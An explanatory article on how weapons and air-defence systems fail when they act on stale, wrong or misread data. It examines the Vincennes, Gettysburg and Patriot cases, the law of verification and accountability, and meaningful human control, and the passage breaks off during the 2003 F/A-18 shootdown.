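# When weapons systems act on bad or stale data: human judgement, meaningful human control and accountability

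## How information reaches a weapon, and what its users must check

Every planned attack relies on information about what is at a place or moving through it. This information comes from radars, cameras, satellites, analysts, informants and databases. Any of it can be wrong, and much of it goes out of date. The known accidents range from air-defence errors in 1988 to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a preliminary US military inquiry traced that strike to an outdated record. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers study such cases to learn where the information went wrong, who could have caught the error in time, and who was held accountable for the result.

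### One target, from photograph to missile

In an invented example, an army keeps artillery shells in a walled warehouse on the edge of a river town. A satellite photographs the warehouse. An analyst sees military lorries and blast walls in the picture and writes an entry with the coordinates, the function "ammunition storage" and the date. The entry goes into a target database, the authoritative record of sites and their military function, which planners use to prepare strikes. The database is meant to let people who have never seen the photograph use the analyst's conclusion, but using it this way is also dangerous.

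Some years later a war begins. Targeting software reads the entry along with thousands of others, puts the warehouse on a map, ranks it by military value and perhaps proposes a weapon. According to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025), militaries often use AI for jobs of this kind, including identifying people and objects, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. A targeting officer nominates the warehouse, a lawyer reviews the nomination and a commander approves it. A ship's crew loads the coordinates, but not the reasons for choosing them, into a cruise missile, which flies to that point and explodes.

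This sequence is the targeting process, which soldiers often call the kill chain. The American version has six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and damage assessment. Checking a building's current use is part of target development. As Just Security reads US doctrine, officers in that phase must use current data and review intelligence from all sources, and may not simply accept a label inherited from a database. Military lawyers take part at every level of command, but a lawyer who starts from the same old database entry will not find the error. Several approvals based on one unexamined entry therefore provide at most one check.

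An air-defence crew goes through much the same steps in seconds or minutes. Its "entry" is a track on a radar screen, and the crew has no time to order a new photograph.

### Five ways an input can fail

The warehouse can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when recorded | The analyst took a grain merchant's lorries for army lorries, and the building never held a shell. | A second analyst, or another kind of sensor |
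| Stale | The army left in the third year and a clinic moved in. | A recent photograph |
| Missing | The entry is right about the warehouse, but no record mentions the school behind its back wall. | A search outside the database |
| Attached to the wrong object | The description fits the warehouse, but the coordinates are those of the bakery across the road. | A comparison of the description with a picture of that exact spot |
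| Correct but misread | The entry says "ammunition storage (former)" and the officer's screen cuts off the last word. | Opening the full record |

Stale data is information that was correct when it was recorded but no longer describes the world. It deserves its own category because the analyst who wrote the entry did nothing wrong. Any fault lies with whoever should have rechecked it.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is an early account of data problems in military autonomy. Holland Michel argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop and test it, and that war makes each of these requirements hard to meet. He concludes that some failures are certain but that no one can predict what they will be, which explains the title. *UNIDIR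 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common data issues as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a case of poor recognition. In an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Enemies can also supply false data on purpose, which in the table's terms is information wrong when recorded. Researchers once put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85.

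The four-part list suits a machine that reads its surroundings through sensors. It is less helpful in the warehouse case, because a stale entry would count as "incorrect data", a label that doesn't show how the error arose. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an older UNIDIR primer (Kostopoulos, 2019), fits that case better because it follows data through creation, collection, organization and use, and a record can go out of date at any stage after the first.

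Later work has mostly looked beyond the machine to include the people and offices around it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Holland Michel's later report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on software that advises human decision-makers, adds mistakes in human-written intelligence, analysts who enter the wrong number or type of targets, and screens that mislead users even when the underlying data are correct. One of its real cases is a US aircraft's 2015 attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the crew mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound. Another case comes from early in the Iraq war, when the satellite coordinates that US forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within 100 metres, an error large enough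 in a town to point to the wrong building.

Cummings (2026) looks to self-driving cars for lessons about military AI. In about half of their crashes, another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. She suspects that many of these cars brake hard for obstacles that do not exist. The evidence is indirect, since a crash record does not establish what the software detected, but the gap is large. Afina, in *Bytes and Battles*, asks what armed forces could learn from civilian rules for handling data. Such rules may do more to address stale records than any improvement in sensors.

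### What software can and cannot recover

A program cannot tell whether the warehouse still holds shells or now houses a clinic if all its inputs are the same in both cases. Suppose those inputs are the entry, the map and the old photograph. The program will make the same recommendation in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. A better program would have the same problem, because it could give different answers to identical inputs only by chance, and a random difference would not depend on what is in the building.

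A better program can treat the age of the entry as evidence. If one in twenty such buildings changed use every year (an invented rate), the chance that a ten-year-old entry was still correct would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That is a strong reason to send a drone to look, but it doesn't show whether this warehouse has changed use.

If the system also receives a photograph from last week, showing an ambulance bay where the loading dock used to be, its inputs are no longer the same as they would be if the building hadn't changed. Even a crude program can then compare the photograph with the database entry and flag the conflict. According to Just Security, such a conflict existed at Minab, where satellite imagery showed a school while the database still listed the site as part of a naval base.

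Such a comparison works only if somebody has connected the second source to the software and the program matches it to the right building. The sources must also be independent. If a contractor compiled a map from the old military record, the two will agree even where the record is wrong. Adding sources doesn't always help, because each has its own inaccuracies and combining them can increase the total uncertainty, as the ICRC report warns. A flag shows only that the sources disagree, and resolving the disagreement takes new evidence and a person with the time and authority to ask for it.

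### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. The Turkish news channel Anews explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so a remotely piloted drone falls outside it if a person chooses each target, and a weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence. The cruise missile in the example is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, however sophisticated its navigation, because people chose the warehouse. If the commander had instead sent an armed drone to circle the town for six hours and attack whatever its camera classified as an artillery lorry, the drone would be an autonomous weapon. The attack would then depend heavily on the camera's classification,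 which no one would check before the explosion, and hardly at all on the old database entry.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, while people formally decide whether to attack. That decision may become little more than a formality. Holland Michel describes a planning tool that cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes in a study, and he expects future systems to merge so many steps that the person at the end can only accept or reject a finished plan. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same kind of target-recognition software could advise a person or control a weapon.

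Requiring a human to approve each attack is also different from having a human supervise the weapon with the power to stop it. A weapon that needs approval attacks only if someone says yes, whereas a supervised weapon attacks unless someone says no. If the operator is distracted, or the enemy has jammed the radio link, the first cannot attack but the second can. A supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. Most states want human control to mean more than a chance to abort at the final moment, according to UNIDIR (2021). Much of the diplomacy uses the term "meaningful human control".

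Human approval can also fail, because people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias). Holland Michel recalls an exception, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a warning system's false report of incoming missiles and so probably helped to prevent a nuclear war. Holland Michel draws a demanding standard from this case, that people must be able to judge correctly whether the system is right or wrong. Even a correct output can support an unlawful attack, for instance when software correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is too badly wounded to fight.

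### The legal duties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of that last phrase, the warehouse is a lawful target if it holds shells today, and what it held when the satellite passed over is at most evidence of what it holds now.

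Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether something normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A database entry that looks certain raises no doubt and so does not trigger this presumption, which means that protecting civilians depends mainly on verification. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or approves an attack must first do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian, and must take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so a radar crew with a minute to spare has to do less checking than planners with weeks. Just Security treats reasonably current data as the minimum. The ICRC, in its observations on Holland Michel's report, adds that relying on the output of a single decision-support system is unlikely to be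 enough.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds it. That law includes the principle of distinction and, according to Just Security, the rules in Articles 52(2) and 57. The presumption in Article 52(3) is less clearly customary. Just Security does not call it custom, and the United States has in the past disputed that it is, though the Pentagon's Law of War Manual supports treating schools as civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. American practice also accepts attacks based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, so disputes over mistaken strikes soon come to concern how carefully anyone checked the target.

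### Five kinds of accountability

"Who is accountable?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them often passes for an answer to the rest.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state whose forces broke a rule must stop the breach and make reparation, even if nobody is convicted. Criminal guilt belongs to individuals and depends on their state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and according to Just Security, neither negligence nor gross negligence is enough. (The United States has not joined that treaty either.) An officer who struck the clinic honestly believing the shells were there has therefore probably committed no war crime, even if the strike was unlawful.

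Military discipline also covers less serious faults. It ranges from a reprimand or the loss of a command to a court-martial. Article 92 of the American military code punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is only negligent. A prosecutor would need to show that the officer had a duty to check the entry, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. Discipline overlaps with criminal law, since a court-martial can convict a person of a crime. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, not a civilian analyst or the company that wrote the software.

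Compensation is money for the injured and the bereaved. A government can pay it as reparation for a breach, or as a gesture without admitting one. Public explanation is an account of what failed, available to the victims and to the citizens in whose name the armed forces acted. Customary law obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and American military rules also require it, but even a thorough inquiry can stay secret. So the clinic's patients might receive a payment, and an officer might lose a command, without anyone outside the military learning how old the entry was.

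## Two warships that misidentified aircraft: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024

Air-defence crews mostly work with information that is seconds old, so stale records are less of a problem for them than for strike planners. Even so, the crews of two American cruisers mistook aircraft for attackers and fired on them. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, and its two crew members ejected and survived. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to the computers that track aircraft and control the missiles.

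### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Most of what is known about the 1988 case comes from the US Navy's own inquiry. In *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded each contact second by second.

That morning the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 0647 GMT the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Its route passed over the gunfight.

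| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What people on the Vincennes did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | First detection, 47 nautical miles away | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable |
| 0650 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles away | The supervisor reported a military radio code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | Officers told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
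| 0652 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held his fire and the warnings continued |
| 0653 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 feet at 14 miles | The captain heard that the aircraft was descending and decided to fire |
| 0654 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet at impact | The captain turned the firing key |

The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it. Captain Will Rogers had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. When the officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

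The flight was also 27 minutes late, so the crew could not match it to the timetable, and nobody answered the radio warnings. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and two control centres, was probably not listening to the civilian one. Even if he was listening, he might not have known that a warning was for him, because the warnings did not clearly identify his aircraft.

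### The IFF reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query to which an aircraft replies with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Vincennes crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. When the identification supervisor read 1100 on his indicator, he announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

The tapes contain no Mode II reply from the airliner, only the Mode III code, 6760, that the control tower had assigned. Fogarty traced the error to the indicator, which displayed replies from one chosen area that the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft out to sea, but the area the indicator was monitoring stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft on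 the ground there replied to the ship's query, its code would have appeared on the indicator as if it came from the airliner. A reply from the ground would not normally reach a ship that far away, but atmospheric layers that morning were carrying radio waves unusually far along the surface.

The tapes establish that the airliner sent only Mode III and, on Fogarty's analysis, that the supervisor did not move the listening area to follow it. Fogarty could only suggest a source for code 1100, either a transport plane or a fighter on the ground. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that this was plausible but that nobody could verify the source. Fogarty also mentions a second Iranian aircraft that was sending code 11 in Mode I, which an operator might misread as 1100. It took off at about the time of the missile launch, so it may have affected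 what some of the crew remembered, but it cannot explain a report made four minutes earlier.

### The track number

Aegis gives every contact a track number, which operators use to call up the contact's speed and altitude. Ships that share tracks over a data link need one number for each aircraft, so a contact's number can change when they combine their data. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but its number changed to 4131 within a few minutes.

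At 0652 a fire-control operator called up the old track number, 4474, for five seconds. That number now referred to a different aircraft, which was 110 miles away and flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, and the operator got that aircraft's data.

This has led to a theory that someone in the control room asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator looked it up and correctly replied that it was descending. The tapes show that the number was reused, but the effect on the decision is only inferred. Fogarty's timeline contains no such exchange and no sign that the distant aircraft was descending. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when Aegis had it at about 380. The speeds they remembered are close to the other aircraft's, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

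Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because track number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. This does not rule out the theory, which depends on somebody looking up track number 4474.

### Why the crew believed in a descent

The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose console showed the correct, rising altitude. Fogarty and the senior officers who reviewed his work could not fully explain this discrepancy.

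The displays may be part of the explanation. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show live altitude. It appeared only as a number on small readouts, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or may have swapped the two figures himself. The figures were easy to confuse because the airliner was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away. From then on the range fell while the altitude rose, so ranges mistaken for altitudes would have suggested a descent. According to Time's *Blaming men not machines*, when the findings leaked, the blame fell on the crew and not on Aegis. Fogarty judged that the system had worked excellently, but his recommendations are hard to reconcile with blaming only the crew, because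 he also asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft.

Fogarty's medical advisers, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, favoured combat stress as the explanation. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an F-14, and by the end he was shouting his reports. Guns were firing, books were sliding off the consoles and the internal voice circuit was overloaded. The diagnosis is plausible but weak as evidence, because the advisers arrived after the hearings had closed and it would have fitted almost any mistake in the expected direction.

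Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at or near the moment of firing, but the tapes show that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Some of the testimony about a descending attacker may therefore be a memory of this fall.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, the USS Stark. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners. A crew with that experience would come to associate a challenge with a warplane, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

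Officers on another frigate, the USS Sides, reached a different conclusion. Two of them thought the contact was a pilgrim flight, though the officer they reported it to did not recall hearing them. Their captain judged it harmless, partly because of its course and because it was emitting no radar signals. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, he made that judgement only seconds before the Vincennes fired. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Sides was about 18 miles away, was not in a gunfight and did not have the aircraft heading straight for it. But it does suggest that the same data could be interpreted as less threatening.

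Critics have blamed Rogers himself. *Iran Air Flight 655* records that some analysts thought him overly aggressive, and that Iran's government holds that the US acted recklessly after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. The radio warnings placed the ship in international waters, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged four years later that the ship had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

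The Navy's evidence on Rogers is mixed. He had said he would fire at 20 miles but then waited, although his air-warfare adviser wanted to engage. But he had also rearranged the watch, moving his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and loading him with radio duties. This left the ship's own air-defence post to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist thought the change had removed a second check on the reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

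Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the altitude error changed the outcome. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that an unidentified aircraft approaching from that airfield without answering would have looked hostile at any altitude. Fogarty's findings fit Crist's view better. He called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

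### Who answered for Iran Air 655

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the first public account was badly wrong. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist disagreed about the air-warfare officer beside Rogers. The officer had passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the console in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the officer faulted for this as Commander Lustig. Crist issued the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe objected that such letters are supposed to be private and that this one could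 not stay private. He also did not think the officer was to blame. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the letter. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret but no formal apology. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the Court had ruled on the merits, and no court decided whether the shooting was unlawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

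### The Gettysburg in 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group. American jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. As the jets returned to the carrier, the crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile arrived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

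The Navy released its investigation report a year later, with many passages blacked out. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night in detail from the report, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes most of what investigators wrote about the equipment.

Several systems that should have identified the jets as American were unreliable. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes the screen displayed stale replies or omitted Mode 5, a secure military reply, and sometimes the IFF data did not match the tracks on the network the group uses to pool its radar data. The ship had also been losing Link 16, a data link. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each aircraft automatically reports its position and identity over this link. Link 16 went down at about six that evening,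 GMT, and came back just after nine, more than two hours before the shooting. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land, and the group's early-warning aircraft also had radar trouble.

Several crew members told investigators that IFF faults had been frequent. But according to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was down. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also thought that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets still in the air were labelled "unknown".

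The planning had also been poor. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. The air-defence briefing had not reached every unit. When commanders reassigned returning strike jets to hunt drones, the ship's captain was so surprised that he called his superiors.

Better information was available on other ships. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that had been labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Investigators also thought the admiral commanding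 the group should have stopped the second shot, which is a demanding standard because both missiles left within about a minute.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They blamed the captain most, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, cohesion and the crew's failure to back one another up, but not the faulty IFF or Link 16.

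The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, according to Marine Corps Times, but officials would not specify what other action they had taken. The Navy withheld the names and penalties of everyone involved, and TWZ reports that a senior officer told reporters he felt no obligation to publish them. In an admission that became public, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice.

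The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shooting. The IFF problem affected cruisers and other ships, so an inquiry that examined only the captain's actions would have left much of the fleet with the same defect.

### What each crew could have checked

The Vincennes's officers misread accurate radar altitude data in 1988, while the Gettysburg's officers acted on degraded data from a failing IFF system in 2024. But each case involved some of both problems. The code 1100 on the Vincennes was probably a genuine reply that the supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft. In 2024, people elsewhere in the group had information that could have corrected the Gettysburg's picture of the situation.

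Both crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility. Silence is stronger evidence of hostility when a friendly or civilian aircraft would be more likely to answer. Suppose a working IFF set fails to get a reply from a friendly jet once in 100 attempts (an invented figure), while a missile never replies. Silence then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by 100. If the set is broken, neither would reply, so silence doesn't change the odds. The Gettysburg's operators could not discount the silence for this reason because nobody had told them the set was broken. On the Vincennes, the unanswered warnings deserved much less weight than the crew gave them, since an airline pilot who wasn't listening would be as silent as an attacker.

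On the Vincennes, the air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude on his own console in a second or two. Even with much more time, the Gettysburg's operators could not have learned from their screens that the contacts were American jets. They needed the previous watch to tell them about the IFF fault, or someone on the carrier to tell them that two aircraft were still returning.

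## Patriot air defence: a clock error in 1991 and friendly fire in 2003

The Patriot is a lorry-mounted US Army system whose radar and computer track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had much less information that could have alerted them to the errors than the officers on the Vincennes did.

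### How the radar predicts a missile's next position

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Patriot's software after Dhahran. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), explains that the computer at first processes everything in the radar beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, it uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then calculates a zone around that point, called the range gate, and filters out everything outside the zone. If the object appears inside the range gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

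The gate cuts the computer's workload, but a misplaced gate makes the computer throw away the echo of a real missile. A Scud travels about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the gate by about 170 metres.

### A third of a second in 100 hours

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To use the count in a prediction, the computer had to convert it to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot represent one third exactly, and the computer's registers were only 24 bits long. Cutting 0.1 off after 23 binary places gives roughly 0.099999905, which is about 0.000000095 too small. Multiplying that shortfall by the clock's count reproduces all the timing errors in GAO's table.

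So the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. The battery at Dhahran had been running for just over 100 hours:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 counts = 3,600,000 counts

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The error in distance depends on the missile's speed. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which makes the error about 575 metres. Its table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and GAO does not explain the difference.

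| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Gate shift in GAO's table | Gate shift at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 575 m |

Either speed leads to the same conclusion. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large.

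GAO's explanation leaves out a step. A clock that is slow by one part in a million hardly affects the interval between two detections a second apart, because nearly all the accumulated error cancels when the computer subtracts one time from the other. The gate moved by hundreds of metres, presumably because the program combined a time that included the full error with one that did not. GAO does not say where in the program this happened.

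### Who knew about the fault

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Project Office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, and they never calculated how long a battery could run before it failed. The calculation was simple: if the gate shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours, it shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours.

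On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have set the clock back to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew at Dhahran could easily have done this every few hours, but nobody had told them they needed to. The new software reached them on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

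The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. An accurate clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent for the Patriot in that war. GAO later credited it with at most four of 47 Scuds.

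### The automatic mode

A Patriot operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but only supervises in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where contacts are more numerous and harder to tell apart. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, recalls that the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all.

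Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army gained great confidence in it. Hawley says he argued for caution in 1992, without success. Over the next decade the Army cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews. The Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

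The Army also had evidence that the software misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, reports that the fault had appeared in a series of operational tests. The developers did not fully fix it, and the crews' training did not cover it.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

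The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

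The Tornado should have answered the query in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

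The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board believed this made the accident more likely, although Mode 1 would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set.

The codes may have been missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Without it, the crew had to talk to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

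The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board put the time they had to decide at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 study puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the symbol first appeared and the time since the last check, but neither source gives the basis for its figure. Waiting would have been reasonable if the crew had a minute, but much less so if they had ten seconds and believed that a missile was heading for them.

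### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

On the night of 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, drawing on a US Central Command summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

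The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only meant to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so taking the launchers off standby caused the first available one to fire. Lieutenant Nathan White saw two missiles rise and tried to evade them, but he had less than ten seconds.

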